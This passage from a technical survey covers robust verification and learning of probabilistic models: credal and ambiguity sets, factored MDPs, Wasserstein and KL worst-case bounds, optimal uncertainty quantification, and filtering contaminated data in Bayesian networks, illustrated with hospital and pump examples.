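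|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft, probability of arriving without collision | 0.628–0.920 | 0.550–0.928 | 0.754–0.850 | 0.769–0.838 |
| Mars rover, probability of success | 0–0.877 | 0.044–0.922 | 0.599–0.635 | Out of time |
| Betting game, expected coins | 17.5–263 | 56.5–65.5 | 56.5–65.5 | 56.5–65.5 |
| Customer engagement, expected cost | 39.1–45.4 | 24–687 | 41.3–43.8 | 41.3–43.8 |
| Two betting games at once, expected coins | 13–110 | 25.4–31.7 | Out of time | Out of time |

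The rover result shows the benefit of using the links most clearly. From the same data, pooled intervals guarantee nothing about the mission, while one interval per formula guarantees a success probability of about 0.6. On this model, which has 1.7 million states, the formula intervals took 2,306 seconds and the pooled intervals took 2,169. For the aircraft, the separate choices gave slightly tighter bounds than the formula intervals but took 4,464 seconds instead of 883.

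Using one interval per parameter is a riskier shortcut. For customer engagement, it did much worse than the pooled intervals, but it was the only one of the three new methods to finish on the two betting games, which had about 185,000 distinct formulas.

A second experiment used the current model to guide data collection, taking the actions that looked best under the most favourable parameters still allowed. The tightest method then reached the same guarantees with up to ten times fewer runs than the pooled intervals.

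Schnitzer and colleagues also compared their sets with ellipsoids around an estimate of the parameters, and concluded that their own sets are consistently tighter. But with one interval per formula on the largest aircraft model, their table lists a tighter range for the ellipsoid (0.768–0.844) than for their method (0.754–0.850). A more important limitation is that the simulated systems all obeyed the assumed formulas, so the experiments measure the benefit of a correct set of links but don't test how often engineers get the links right.

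### Systems made of several components

In many systems, the state consists of several components that change at the same time. Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2025) study decision processes of this kind in *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs*. One example is a network of computers, each either working or down. A computer's chance of failing by the next step depends on its own state and its neighbours' states. Given the current state and the action, the components change independently, so the probability of the next overall state is a product of one probability per component. These dependencies form a Bayesian network with arrows from each time step to the next.

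The structure greatly reduces the number of unknowns. Ten computers have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 joint states and so over a million possible transitions, but if each computer depends only on itself and two neighbours, ten tables with eight rows each are enough to describe them. Each row then gets more data and a larger share of the allowed error δ.

Each row of the transition matrix has its own credal set, and here the row's distribution may change to any other in that set at every step. As in a credal network, the worst case lies at a combination of the sets' extreme points, and the number of combinations can grow exponentially.

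A simple relaxation multiplies the ends of the intervals. Suppose one computer fails with probability p between 0.2 and 0.6, and another with probability q between 0.1 and 0.3. The paper uses these intervals to show that the relaxation allows joint distributions that no p and q can produce. One such distribution has both computers failing with probability 0.18 and the first alone failing with probability 0.14. But a probability of 0.18 for both requires p = 0.6 and q = 0.3, so the first alone must fail with probability 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42.

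The effect on a safety bound can be large. Suppose the bad event is that exactly one of the two computers fails. Its true worst-case probability is 0.58, at p = 0.6 and q = 0.1, but the multiplied intervals give a bound of 0.70. McCormick envelopes retain p and q as well as the products, and here they give exactly 0.58.

The paper's experiments allowed each probability to move by up to 0.025. In all seven benchmarks, the envelopes matched the exact worst-case value to the reported precision, while multiplied intervals were off by 8% to 36%. For an aircraft model with 11,153 states, the exact method took 2,536 seconds, the envelopes 44 and the multiplied intervals 6. In a stock-trading model, however, the envelopes took as long as the exact method.

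The largest benefit was in learning. On the aircraft benchmark, a method that ignored the components needed a million simulated runs to reach a given guarantee. Using the components with multiplied intervals reduced this to about 100,000 runs, and using them with McCormick envelopes reduced it to about 60,000.

These savings depend on the components changing independently given the current state. Suppose two computers each fail with probability 0.1, but only because of a power cut that stops both. The factored model can learn both failure rates exactly and still put the probability of a joint failure at 0.01 instead of 0.1. The intervals around the two rates would both have to extend to about 0.32 for their product to include the true probability.

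## Worst cases over all distributions near an estimate

To allow for dependencies such as the one caused by the power cut, a credal set can instead contain every distribution within a chosen distance of a single estimated distribution P, whatever the dependencies between the variables. Researchers call such a set an ambiguity ball, and the chosen distance is its radius. Different ways of measuring the distance can give very different worst cases.

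### Changing the weights of outcomes

Suppose the bad event has probability p under P and q under another distribution Q in the ball. Let b(x) be 1 if outcome x belongs to the bad event and 0 otherwise.

The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that Q and P give to any event. It is half the L1 distance used earlier for table rows. In a ball of radius r, the definition gives

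q ≤ p + r

This bound is exact when it is at most 1, because Q can move probability r from safe outcomes to an unsafe one.

The chi-squared distance is Σ (Q(x) − P(x))² / P(x), so a given difference counts for more where P is small. The differences Q(x) − P(x) sum to zero, and therefore

q − p = Σ (Q(x) − P(x)) × (b(x) − p)

If we divide the first factor by √P(x), multiply the second by it and apply the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a ball of radius ρ gives

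q ≤ p + √(ρ × p × (1 − p))

This bound is also exact as long as it is at most 1. Multiplying the probabilities of all bad outcomes by one factor and those of all other outcomes by another gives a Q that reaches it.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence defined earlier, here KL(Q, P), is the average log-likelihood lost by using P when Q is true. For any positive number c, Jensen's inequality gives

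ln Σ P(x) × exp(c × b(x)) ≥ c × q − KL(Q, P)

The sum on the left equals 1 − p + p × exp(c), so in a ball of radius η

q ≤ [ln(1 − p + p × exp(c)) + η] / c

Every positive c gives a sound bound. Birmpa, Feng and colleagues (2021) prove in *Model Uncertainty and Correctability for Directed Graphical Models* that the lowest bound over all c is the exact worst case. For p = 0.001 and η = 0.01 nats, c = 1 gives 0.0117 and the best choice, c ≈ 2.1, gives 0.0082, so the risk can rise about eightfold within this ball.

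The next table gives the worst case for other estimates, always with a radius of 0.01:

| Estimated probability | Total variation | Kullback–Leibler | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 (untreated severe case) | 0.035 | 0.050 | 0.041 |
| 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.0082 | 0.0042 |
| 0.000033 (smoothed pump estimate) | 0.010 | 0.0029 | 0.00061 |
| 0 | 0.010 | 0 | 0 |

The table does not show which distance is best, because a radius of 0.01 means something different in each column. But the worst-case risks of rare events are sensitive to the radius. In the KL column, the hospital's risk doubles, while the pump's rises 87-fold. This happens because, as described earlier, a large relative error in a rare event's probability lowers the log-likelihood very little.

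The last row shows a different problem. If P gives the bad event probability zero and Q does not, KL(Q, P) is infinite, so a KL ball around P excludes Q however large the radius. Every distribution in the ball then gives the event probability zero, and a check over the ball will certify any limit on that probability.

### Moving probability to new outcomes

Suppose a hospital measures how much each dose from a pump differs from the prescribed amount. No recorded dose is in the unsafe range, but 10% are only 0.5 ml from it, and the rest are much farther. The distributions in a KL ball around these records can differ in how often each recorded value occurs, but they cannot include new values, so the worst-case probability of an unsafe dose is zero.

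The Wasserstein distance also depends on how far apart the values are. It is the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn P into Q. Moving a share m of the doses from the nearest group to the unsafe range, 0.5 ml away, gives an average distance of 0.5 × m ml. With a radius of 0.01 ml, m can be at most 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, so the worst-case probability of an unsafe dose is 2%.

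This difference motivated Blanchet and Murthy's *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport* (2016). They point out that two models can produce the same samples with high probability and still have an infinite KL divergence. For example, an insurer may replace a detailed model of its reserves, which change in separate steps, with Brownian motion, a continuous random path that is easier to calculate with. A Wasserstein distance can measure how good this replacement is, while KL divergence cannot.

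Their proof also gives a bound that is easy to compute. Let d(x) be the distance from x to the unsafe range, and let λ be any nonnegative number. If probability moves from x to y, then

b(y) ≤ max(0, 1 − λ × d(x)) + λ × distance(x, y)

When y is safe, the left side is zero. When y is unsafe, the distance from x to y is at least d(x), so the right side is at least 1. Averaging over all the moves, in a ball of radius δ, gives

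q ≤ λ × δ + Σ P(x) × max(0, 1 − λ × d(x))

In the dose example, λ = 2 gives the exact answer of 0.02. If the other doses are at least 1 ml from the unsafe range, λ = 1 gives a safe but looser bound of 0.06. Blanchet and Murthy prove that, under broad conditions, the best λ gives the exact worst case.

For a loss that changes gradually with the outcome, *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019) gives a simpler bound, which is the expected loss under P plus the radius times the loss function's steepest slope. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) extends this bound to other measures of risk. For the average loss over the worst 5% of cases, the added term is 20 times as large.

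*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* also gives a lower bound, found by moving whole samples, but this can miss the worst case. If the hospital has only 30 records, moving one of the three records nearest the unsafe range into that range shifts the distribution by 0.5/30 ≈ 0.017 ml, which exceeds the radius of 0.01. Moving whole records therefore gives a risk of zero, although moving part of a record's probability gives a risk of 2%.

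A Wasserstein ball requires a meaningful distance between outcomes. Doses have one, but someone would have to invent one for strains of a disease. If every pair of different outcomes is 1 apart, the Wasserstein distance equals total variation. When outcomes differ in several ways, such as the size and timing of a dose, using a single distance also requires deciding how much each difference counts relative to the others. *Path-Space Model Risk via Signature-Induced Optimal Transport* (2026) avoids this by allowing several transport costs, each with its own limit.

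### A ball around the network or a set for each row

Birmpa and colleagues place a KL ball around a whole Bayesian network. The ball contains networks with different table entries, extra arrows or fewer variables, as long as their KL divergence from the original is at most the radius.

The network in the treatment example has no arrow between test and symptoms. At a prevalence of 0.05, the distribution that has this arrow and leaves 86% of s3 patients untreated is about 0.016 nats from the network, so such a ball can include it. In a ball of that radius, the worst-case probability of an untreated severe case is 0.058, so the looser limit of 0.06 holds for every distribution in the ball. The hospital's ranges for separate rows exclude the distribution with the arrow.

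But the row ranges include changes that the ball leaves out. Raising the prevalence from 0.05 to 0.1 moves the distribution 0.021 nats from the estimate, and also raising every strain's symptom rate to its upper limit increases this to 0.059. When each row has its own set, every row can reach its limit at once, whereas a ball limits the combined size of all the changes.

The worst distribution in the ball multiplies the probability of each bad outcome by 2.3 and that of every other outcome by 0.97. Under this distribution, 39% of s3 patients who test positive have symptoms, compared with 78% of those who test negative, so the test and symptoms are no longer independent given the strain. Such reweighting preserves the network's independences if no variable has more than one parent and the bad event concerns only one variable, or a variable and its parent. Otherwise, it usually creates new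 dependence. If the hospital is certain of its graph, the bound is still valid but may be higher than necessary.

Birmpa and colleagues also change one component at a time, either keeping its parents or allowing new ones. With a budget of 0.01 nats, this gives the following results for the treatment network:

| What may change | Worst-case probability of an untreated severe case |
|---|---|
| Symptom table, with the same parents | 0.025 |
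| Symptom table, with the test as a possible new parent | 0.040 |
| Prevalence table | 0.042 |
| Everything | 0.050 |

The hospital should therefore collect data on prevalence and on the link between test and symptoms before refining the symptom rates. Birmpa and colleagues applied such a ranking to a model for choosing fuel-cell materials, then improved the most influential parts with better data or more flexible components.

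A third option is to limit each variable's own distribution and leave the dependence between variables open. *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk in Marginal Problems via Optimal Transport* (Fan, Park and Xu, 2023) studies sets in which each variable has its own Wasserstein ball. For two computers that each fail with probability 0.1, such a set includes the case where a power cut stops both, even if both radii are zero. A KL ball around the model with independent failures would need a radius of 0.33 nats to include that case, and would then also include many unrelated changes.

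### Choosing the radius

If the only concern is sampling error, the sample size can determine the radius. Let F be the observed frequencies in N records. The likelihood of another distribution Q, relative to the maximum, is

exp(−N × KL(F, Q))

A likelihood region is therefore a KL ball with the two distributions in the opposite order. This order matters for events that have never occurred, because KL(F, Q) stays finite when Q assigns them some probability. With a radius of 0.01, Q can assign such an event a probability of up to 1 − exp(−0.01), or about 0.01. When every outcome is common and the radius is small, the two orders give nearly the same ball.

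By Wilks's theorem, a ball with about 95% confidence in large samples has radius z/(2N) for N records, where z is the 95% point of a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom fewer than the number of outcomes. Strain, test and symptoms together have 12 outcomes, so a radius of 0.01 requires about 1,000 complete records. A joint table of twenty yes/no variables needs about 52 million records for the same radius. The approximation is unreliable if many outcomes are rare. If the graph is known to be correct and has 160 free parameters, about 9,500 records are enough, so protecting against missing arrows requires far more data.

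Wasserstein balls have a similar difficulty. For continuous data with d > 2 dimensions, the distance between a sample of N points and the true distribution typically shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/d). With ten dimensions, halving the radius takes about a thousand times as much data.

When the ball has to cover the error of a simplified model, Blanchet and Murthy suggest running the detailed and simplified models on the same random events and pairing their results. The average distance between the paired results is an upper bound on the Wasserstein distance between the two models, so it can serve as the radius. If the analyst estimates that average from simulations, the radius also needs a margin for sampling error.

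None of these methods gives a radius for a shift to a new population. Birmpa and colleagues either let the user choose the radius as a stress test or estimate the divergence between the model and the available data. But the available data may all come from the old population, and a user rarely has grounds to choose 0.01 nats over 0.1. For an event with an estimated probability of 0.001, radii of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 nats give worst-case probabilities of 0.0027, 0.0082 and 0.037, so an arbitrary choice of radius can decide whether the system passes.

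Past shifts can guide the choice of radius, but they do not remove the problem. The shift from the hospital's first region to its second, where the prevalence of s3 is 0.09 instead of 0.01, measures 0.12 nats. In the first region, the estimated probability of an untreated severe case is 0.005. A ball of radius 0.12 around that region's estimated distribution allows the probability to reach 0.07, but in the second region it is actually 0.045. The ball gives a higher value because it contains every change of up to that size, including those that increase the bad event's probability most. Limiting the prevalence to 0.1 gives a worst case of 0.05 and is much easier for a doctor to check. A ball is more useful when nobody can say which part of the model is likely to change. Analysts can also avoid choosing a radius in advance by calculating how far the distribution can be from the estimate before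 the property fails.

### When only ranges and averages are known

Sometimes there is no estimated distribution to put a ball around. Suppose a hospital knows only that a pump's doses are off by 0.1 ml on average, and that an error of 2 ml or more is dangerous. If a share q of doses had such an error, they alone would add at least 2q ml to the average, so q is at most 0.05. This bound, an instance of Markov's inequality, can't be lowered without more information, because 5% of doses could be off by 2 ml and the rest by nothing.

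*Optimal Uncertainty Quantification* (Owhadi, Sullivan and colleagues, 2010) generalises this calculation. It finds the highest and lowest failure probabilities consistent with everything known about a system and its inputs. Both the input distribution and the function that turns inputs into results may be unknown.

Owhadi and colleagues' main example is a steel ball, 1.778 mm across, fired at a steel plate. Failure means the ball does not perforate the plate. The plate is between 1.524 and 2.667 mm thick, the speed is between 2.1 and 2.8 km/s, and the angle of impact is at most 30 degrees from head-on. These three inputs are independent, and the average hole area is between 5.5 and 7.5 mm². They also have a formula for the hole's area, fitted to 56 experiments, which they treat as exact in one of the calculations.

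| Information and method | Upper bound on the probability of no perforation |
|---|---|
| Average area and the largest effect of each input, using McDiarmid's inequality (a standard bound) | 66.4% |
| The same information, exact worst case | 43.7% |
| Average area and the formula, numerical search | 37.9% |

The standard inequality is safe, but its bound is more than 20 percentage points higher than it needs to be because it uses the information inefficiently. Owhadi and colleagues also show that reducing the effect of the angle would not lower the 43.7% bound, so an experiment to reduce it would not help certify the system on this information.

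With the formula known, the search covers all distributions of thickness, speed and angle. Owhadi and colleagues prove that it only needs to consider distributions in which each input has at most two values. In the worst case they found, every impact is head-on at 2.289 km/s. The thinnest plates are 62.1% of the total, and their holes of about 8.9 mm² are just large enough to keep the average at 5.5 mm². The other 37.9% are the thickest plates, which the ball does not perforate at that speed.

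The figure of 37.9% comes from a genetic algorithm, and the paper does not prove that the algorithm found the maximum, so it cannot be used to certify a limit. The 43.7% bound follows from a theorem. Both are far above the limits in many safety claims, such as the 10⁻⁹ per flight hour that the paper cites for catastrophic events in aviation. Ranges and averages alone will rarely be enough to certify a limit that small.

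*A Learning-Based Optimal Uncertainty Quantification Method* (2022) applies the same approach to a magnesium plate whose material properties are uncertain. The paper defines its set of distributions using ranges and statistical moments, which are averages of powers of a quantity, such as its mean and mean square.

### Sets of input distributions for neural networks

Berrada and colleagues use similar information to verify a neural network that should be less confident about unfamiliar images than familiar ones. They allow every noise distribution with a given range and a limit on how often large values occur. For a random pair of images, one familiar and one unfamiliar, they bound the probability that the network is more confident about the familiar one. For a small image classifier, the noise range alone guarantees a probability of at least 5.4%, and adding the limit on large values raises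 this to 23.2%. Both guarantees are below the 50% expected from guessing, but the network's actual score may be much higher.

*Distributionally Robust Statistical Verification with Imprecise Neural Networks* (Dutta, Caprio and colleagues, 2024) studies systems, such as a walking robot, that can be simulated but not described with a simple formula. Each run starts from an initial state and receives a performance score. The goal is to find a score that the system reaches with probability at least 95% for every distribution of initial states in a set.

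An imprecise neural network is a group of ordinary networks, three in the experiments, that all predict the score. Their highest and lowest predictions are the upper and lower estimates. The verification tool Sherlock finds the initial state where these estimates are farthest apart. The method then runs the simulator near that state and retrains the networks, repeating this process 20 times. Finally, Sherlock finds the lowest estimate over the explored region.

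The guarantee comes from the training objective, which penalises scores outside the two estimates and adds β times the gap between them. At the exact minimum, the average amount by which a score exceeds the upper estimate is β/2, and the same holds below the lower estimate. By Markov's inequality, the score misses by λβ or more on either side with probability at most

(β/2) / (λβ) = 1/(2λ)

The total for both sides is 1/λ, so setting λ = 20 and widening the estimates by 20β on each side gives 95% confidence. This holds for every distribution in the ε-contamination set around a mixture of uniform distributions over the explored regions.

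Dutta and colleagues tested the method on ten simulated control tasks with 4 to 47 input dimensions. With 4,200 training runs per task, more than 99% of 20,000 new runs scored above the lower bound in every task. They also compared the method with conformal prediction, which sets the width of its intervals from errors on a separate sample and assumes that new cases come from the same distribution. When the distribution changed, the method covered at least 99% of cases, while conformal prediction covered 91% to 100% and fell below 95% in six of the ten tasks.

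However, its intervals were often much wider, which makes high coverage easier to achieve. For the inverted pendulum, they were 35 times as wide. Conformal prediction had also fallen below 95% in four tasks without a shift, so the test does not isolate the effect of the shift. The experiments also cannot fully confirm the theorem's assumptions, which are that training finds the exact minimum of the worst-case objective and that the true distribution belongs to the set. Training usually finds only an approximate minimum, and good results on uniformly sampled initial states do not show how the method performs under the worst distribution in the set.

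In *Propagation of interval belief structures and imprecise copulas for neural network verification*, Pifarre-Esquerda, Goubault and Putot (2026) pass bounds through the network itself instead of using learned estimates. An interval belief structure divides an input's possible values into intervals and gives each one a lowest and a highest probability. An imprecise copula limits how the inputs can depend on one another.

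As an invented example, suppose each of two inputs lies between 1 and 2 with probability 0.05 to 0.1, and otherwise between 0 and 1. The network adds them, and a sum above 3 is unsafe. The sum can exceed 3 only if both inputs are in the higher interval. The probability of this is at most 0.1 if their dependence is unknown, and at most 0.01 if they are independent. The lower bound on the probability of an unsafe sum is zero in both cases, because two inputs in the higher interval may add up to only 2.

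The method repeats this calculation for the weighted sums in each layer and then applies the layer's activation function. At the output, it gives lower and upper bounds on the probability that a linear safety property holds. Pifarre-Esquerda and colleagues prove that these bounds hold for every input distribution within the given limits, so they do not depend on successful training or sampling.

The amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of neurons per layer, and the number of intervals grows exponentially from one layer to the next. Ten inputs with five intervals each produce almost ten million combinations in the first layer. Merging intervals would reduce the computation but loosen the bounds. The paper includes no implementation or experiments, so it is not yet known whether the method can give useful bounds for networks of practical size.

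## Fitting models that tolerate bad data

Analysts usually centre an ambiguity ball on the maximum-likelihood fit, so if some records are wrong, the centre is wrong too. Several methods replace maximum likelihood with a fit that tolerates bad records or a change of population. Most return a single distribution. It can be a much better estimate, but a verifier given only that distribution has no bound on how far it is from the true one.

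### Models of corruption

In the contamination model that Peter Huber introduced in 1964, the records come from a distribution in an ε-contamination set around the true one, so on average a fraction ε of them are bad. The bad records are generated independently of the good ones. The strong contamination model allows worse corruption, because an adversary inspects all the clean records before replacing a fraction ε of them with arbitrary ones. The strong model covers stuck sensors and typing errors as well as deliberate falsification.

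An adversary of this kind can also remove rare events from the data. If a pump's alarm misses a fault once in 10,000 uses, altering about one record in 10,000 is enough to erase every miss. The data then look the same as if the alarm never failed, so no fitting method can recover the true rate.

Guarantees also depend on what the adversary knows. *Learning Gaussian Graphical Models from a Glauber Trajectory Without Mixing* (2026) considers records that arrive in sequence, where a corrupted record can depend only on earlier ones. Its estimator for variances still works if the adversary knows the whole sequence in advance, but its estimator for means does not.

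### How small errors add up

*Robust Learning of Fixed-Structure Bayesian Networks* (Cheng, Diakonikolas and colleagues, 2018) studies the strong model for Bayesian networks. The graph is known, the variables are all yes/no, and every record is complete, but an adversary has altered a fraction ε of the records. The task is to recover the probability tables, which could be estimated from the observed frequencies if the data were clean.

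Suppose a hospital owns 100 pumps, each running half the time independently of the others, and its backup power fails if 60 or more run at once (the figures are invented). The true probability of failure is 0.028. A logging error has recorded every pump as off in 10% of the records, so each pump's observed frequency is 0.45 instead of 0.5. A network fitted to these frequencies gives failure a probability of 0.0018, about a sixteenth of the true value.

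Each of the 100 frequencies is off by at most 0.05, but all are off in the same direction. The total variation distance between the fitted network and the true one is about 0.38, and with 400 pumps it would be about 0.68. The distance grows with the square root of the number of pumps as long as it is small. Counting the bad event directly in the corrupted records would give an estimate of 0.026, so most of the error comes from fitting each pump separately and multiplying the results.

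### The filtering algorithm

The all-off records are easy to miss if one looks at a single pump, but 100 independent pumps would almost never be off together. Cheng and colleagues' algorithm looks for such joint patterns:

1. Compute the observed frequency for each table row.
2. Turn each record into a list of numbers with one entry per row. If the record's parent values match the row, the entry is the observed value (0 or 1). Otherwise it is the row's frequency from step 1.
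3. Compute how each pair of entries varies together. In clean data from the given graph, different entries are uncorrelated.
4. Find the weighting of the entries that shows the strongest joint variation, which is the leading eigenvector of the matrix from step 3 with its diagonal set to zero. If the variation is small, return the current frequencies.
5. Otherwise, score every record by this weighting, remove those with more extreme scores than clean data could explain, and start again.

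The correlation between any two pumps is only 0.09, but added up over all pairs, these correlations give an eigenvalue of about 2.2, compared with nearly zero for a large clean sample. The weighting treats all pumps equally, so a record's score depends on how many are running. The records with all pumps off lie ten standard deviations from the clean average. Removing them returns the frequencies to 0.5 and the estimated probability to 0.028.

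The algorithm uses the graph to decide which records are suspicious. If the all-off records came from real power cuts, they would be evidence that the pumps are not independent, and the filter would delete that evidence. A hospital should therefore find out what the removed records have in common before trusting the fit.

### The guarantee and the experiments

Let α be the lowest probability of any combination of parent values, and let every table entry lie between c and 1 − c. Cheng and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the total variation distance between the fitted network and the true one is at most

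ε × √ln(1/ε) / (α × c)

up to a constant factor. This requires α to be at least of order ε × √ln(1/ε) / c, and the number of records to be roughly the number of table rows divided by ε², up to logarithmic factors. Even with clean data, some networks need nearly that many. The number of variables does not appear in the error bound, which is the main advance over earlier fast methods.

The bound is much less useful for rare events. In the pump example with a fault rate of 0.02 and an alarm failure rate of 0.005, α × c is 0.0001. If we ignore the constant, ε would have to be about one in a billion to keep the error below the limit of 0.00005, and the theorem would then require over 10¹⁸ records. The guarantee covers every event at once, and a rare event needs far more precision than most others.

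The filter did better in experiments than the theorem's conditions suggest. Cheng and colleagues generated networks with 100 to 1,000 parameters and replaced 10% of the records. Many of the table entries were close to 0 or 1, where the theorem is weak or does not apply. The filter's error was still nearly the same as that of ordinary frequencies computed from the good records alone, and lower than that of ordinary frequencies computed from the corrupted data. The filter also had lower error than RANSAC, which fits many random subsamples and keeps the best fit, even though they let RANSAC use the true network to choose that fit.

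They also tested the filter on alarm, a patient-monitoring network converted to 61 yes/no variables, with a million records and 5% to 40% corruption. The filter again had the smallest error, which rose gradually with the share of corrupted records. However, the bad records came from randomly generated distributions, not from an adversary trying to defeat the filter. Cheng and colleagues estimated total variation by sampling, with an error of up to about 0.004, 80 times the pump's limit.

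They leave open the case where the graph is unknown. *Robust Learnability of Sample-Compressible Distributions under Noisy or Adversarial Perturbations* (2025) uses a different method to give guarantees for a broad class of distributions. If an adversary can corrupt at most s records, splitting the data into 2s + 1 groups leaves at least s + 1 groups untouched. The method builds candidate distributions from part of the data and tests them on the rest, but the number of candidates may be exponential. For classifiers, *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (2026) proves that the error rate can come close to the share of corrupted records if the learner knows the distribution of the inputs.

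### Bad records and changed populations

Filtering assumes that some records are wrong but the underlying distribution is stable, whereas distributionally robust optimisation usually assumes that the records are accurate but the distribution will change. In *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics*, Blanchet, Li and colleagues (2024) explain why the two approaches treat unusual records in opposite ways. A statistician who acts after contamination can try to undo the damage, so it makes sense to look for the most favourable clean distribution that could have produced the data. If the shift is still to come, the statistician has to prepare for the least favourable distribution.

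*Automatic Outlier Rectification via Optimal Transport* (2024) calls the set of possible clean distributions a rectification set. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* notes that choosing the best distribution in a set instead of the worst reproduces many classical estimators for data with outliers.

Suppose one pump record in a hundred shows a dose error of 10 ml and the rest show almost none. A robust statistician may discard the 10 ml records as typing errors, while distributionally robust fitting gives them extra weight. With a Kullback–Leibler ball of radius 0.01 nats, these records can count for 2.7% of the data instead of 1%. The extra weight makes the fit worse if the records are typing errors, but discarding them removes the only evidence of overdoses if they are real.

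### Robust fitting as regularisation

Distributionally robust fitting replaces the average log-loss in maximum likelihood with the highest expected log-loss over an ambiguity ball:

min over θ of [ max over Q in the ball of E_Q(−ln P_θ(x)) ]

Here P_θ is the fitted model and E_Q is the average under Q. For a single yes/no variable, we can solve this by hand. Let p be the observed frequency of "yes", and suppose the true frequency q may differ from it by at most r. The expected log-loss is

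−q × ln θ − (1 − q) × ln(1 − θ)

which is linear in q, so its maximum lies at an end of the range. If θ is below 1/2, "yes" is the more costly outcome and the worst case is q = p + r. If θ is above 1/2, it is q = p − r. In both cases the worst-case loss is

−p × ln θ − (1 − p) × ln(1 − θ) + r × |ln(θ / (1 − θ))|

The first two terms are the ordinary log-loss. The last is a penalty on the log-odds, so robust fitting here is maximum likelihood with regularisation, and r is the strength of the penalty. The solution moves the estimate towards 1/2 by r, but not past it. With r = 0.05, a symptom rate of 0.6 becomes 0.55. An alarm with no recorded failures gets a failure rate of r instead of zero. Smoothing with evenly divided imaginary cases also moves estimates towards 1/2, but its effect shrinks as records accumulate, while r stays fixed unless the analyst reduces it.

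*Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory* connects this result to a general principle. Under log-loss, the robust choice for a suitable set of distributions is the member with maximum entropy, the least predictable one. For a yes/no variable, that is the member whose probability of "yes" is closest to 1/2.

In larger models, the penalty depends on the type of ball. According to Blanchet and colleagues, Wasserstein balls lead to penalties on the size of a model's weights, as in lasso and ridge regression, while divergence balls lead to penalties on how much the loss varies between records. An analyst who regularises may therefore already be fitting robustly without having explicitly chosen a radius.

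### Robust likelihood in parametric models

In *Distributionally Robust Parametric Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2020) apply the idea to models such as logistic regression, in which a formula gives the output's distribution for each input. They centre the ball on a fitted model of the same family. The input frequencies and the output distributions can vary within separate radii, but each output distribution stays in its family. The fitting problem is convex for many common models. If the radii shrink to zero as data accumulate, and some further conditions hold, the estimate converges to the true parameters.

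In simulations of models for counts, Nguyen and colleagues' method cut the average divergence from the true output distribution. With 50 records, the reduction was about 70% compared with maximum likelihood and 15% compared with the better of two standard penalties. With 500 records, the reductions were 22% and 6%. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers used the true distribution to choose the best settings for every method with adjustable settings.

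With settings chosen on separate validation data, the robust fit classified more cases correctly than maximum likelihood on four of eight real data sets and fewer on the other four. The largest gain was 1.2 percentage points. Robust fitting is thus most useful when data are scarce, and ordinary regularisation provides much of the same benefit.

### Learning the graph

Errors in the graph, such as the missing arrow between test and symptoms, can matter as much as errors in the tables. *Distributionally Robust Skeleton Learning of Discrete Bayesian Networks* (Li and Ziebart, 2023) aims to learn a network's skeleton, its graph without the arrow directions, from data that may be corrupted.

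The method encodes each value of a variable as a short list of numbers and predicts each variable from all the others with a linear formula. Variables with nonzero weights count as neighbours of the variable being predicted. The weights minimise the worst-case expected squared error, rather than the log-loss, over all distributions in a Wasserstein or Kullback–Leibler ball around the observed data. For the Kullback–Leibler ball, a standard optimiser can solve this convex problem. For the Wasserstein ball, finding the worst distribution is NP-hard, so the method uses a greedy search that may miss it.

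Their theorem gives a number of records sufficient to recover the whole skeleton with high probability. This number is polynomial in the number of variables, or logarithmic if no variable has more than a fixed number of neighbours. The theorem requires, among other conditions, that real neighbours have a clear influence and that other variables not resemble them too closely. It also assumes that all records come from the true network, so it does not cover the corrupted data that motivated the method.

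The experiments do include corrupted data. The following F1 scores are for 1,000 records. A score of 1 means the method found exactly the right connections. MMPC is an older method based on independence tests.

| Network and data | Wasserstein | Kullback–Leibler | Ordinary regularisation | MMPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| asia (8 variables), clean | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| asia, about 20% of records replaced | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
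| alarm (37 variables), clean | 0.48 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| alarm, about 20% of records replaced | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| alarm, about 20% of entries altered | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.55 | 0.43 |

On asia, the robust methods do worse than MMPC with clean data and better with corrupted data, an expected trade-off. But ordinary regularisation matches them there and does far better on the corrupted alarm data. Li and Ziebart report an advantage for the robust versions under heavy corruption on a five-variable network. The results on alarm, a larger network, give little reason to prefer them, and even the best-scoring method there gets many connections wrong or misses them.

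### Corruption and shift together

A hospital may have bad records and also plan to open a clinic elsewhere, where patients may differ. Enlarging the Wasserstein ball to cover both problems works poorly, because the worst distribution in it may give the bad records even more weight. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas, 2025) treats the two problems separately. It defines the ball around the unobserved clean distribution, whose necessary properties are estimated from the corrupted records.

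For models such as logistic regression, robust fitting over this ball reduces to ordinary fitting with a penalty. The algorithm then improves the weights step by step. Most of what it needs from the data is averages, which it computes with a filter similar to that of Cheng and colleagues. The fitted model's worst-case expected loss is within a constant times √ε of the best possible. The constant depends on the spread of the inputs and the size of the best weights, but not directly on the number of inputs. The number of records needed is roughly the number of inputs divided by ε.

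Li and colleagues describe this as the first rigorous guarantee with an efficient algorithm for both problems at once. The error shrinks slowly, because reducing ε from 1% to 0.01% reduces √ε only from 0.1 to 0.01. The analyst must also supply the corruption level and the radius. The data alone cannot determine the corruption level, since the all-off records could be 10% corruption or a true record of power cuts.

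### The worst case for prediction

A robust fit protects against bad predictions but not against the bad event, even when the set of distributions is right. With the hospital's original ranges for the prevalence and symptom rate of s3, the network with the lowest worst-case log-loss has a prevalence of 0.1 and a symptom rate of 0.5, because these values make patients hardest to predict.

This network happens to give the true worst case of 0.05 for the present treatment rule. It also gives 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 for the alternative rule, which treats everyone with symptoms, but that rule's true worst case is 0.06. With a limit of 0.055, the alternative rule would pass under the robust fit but fail a check of the whole set. The pull towards 1/2 raises the estimate of a rare failure, which is usually cautious, but lowers the estimate of a common one.

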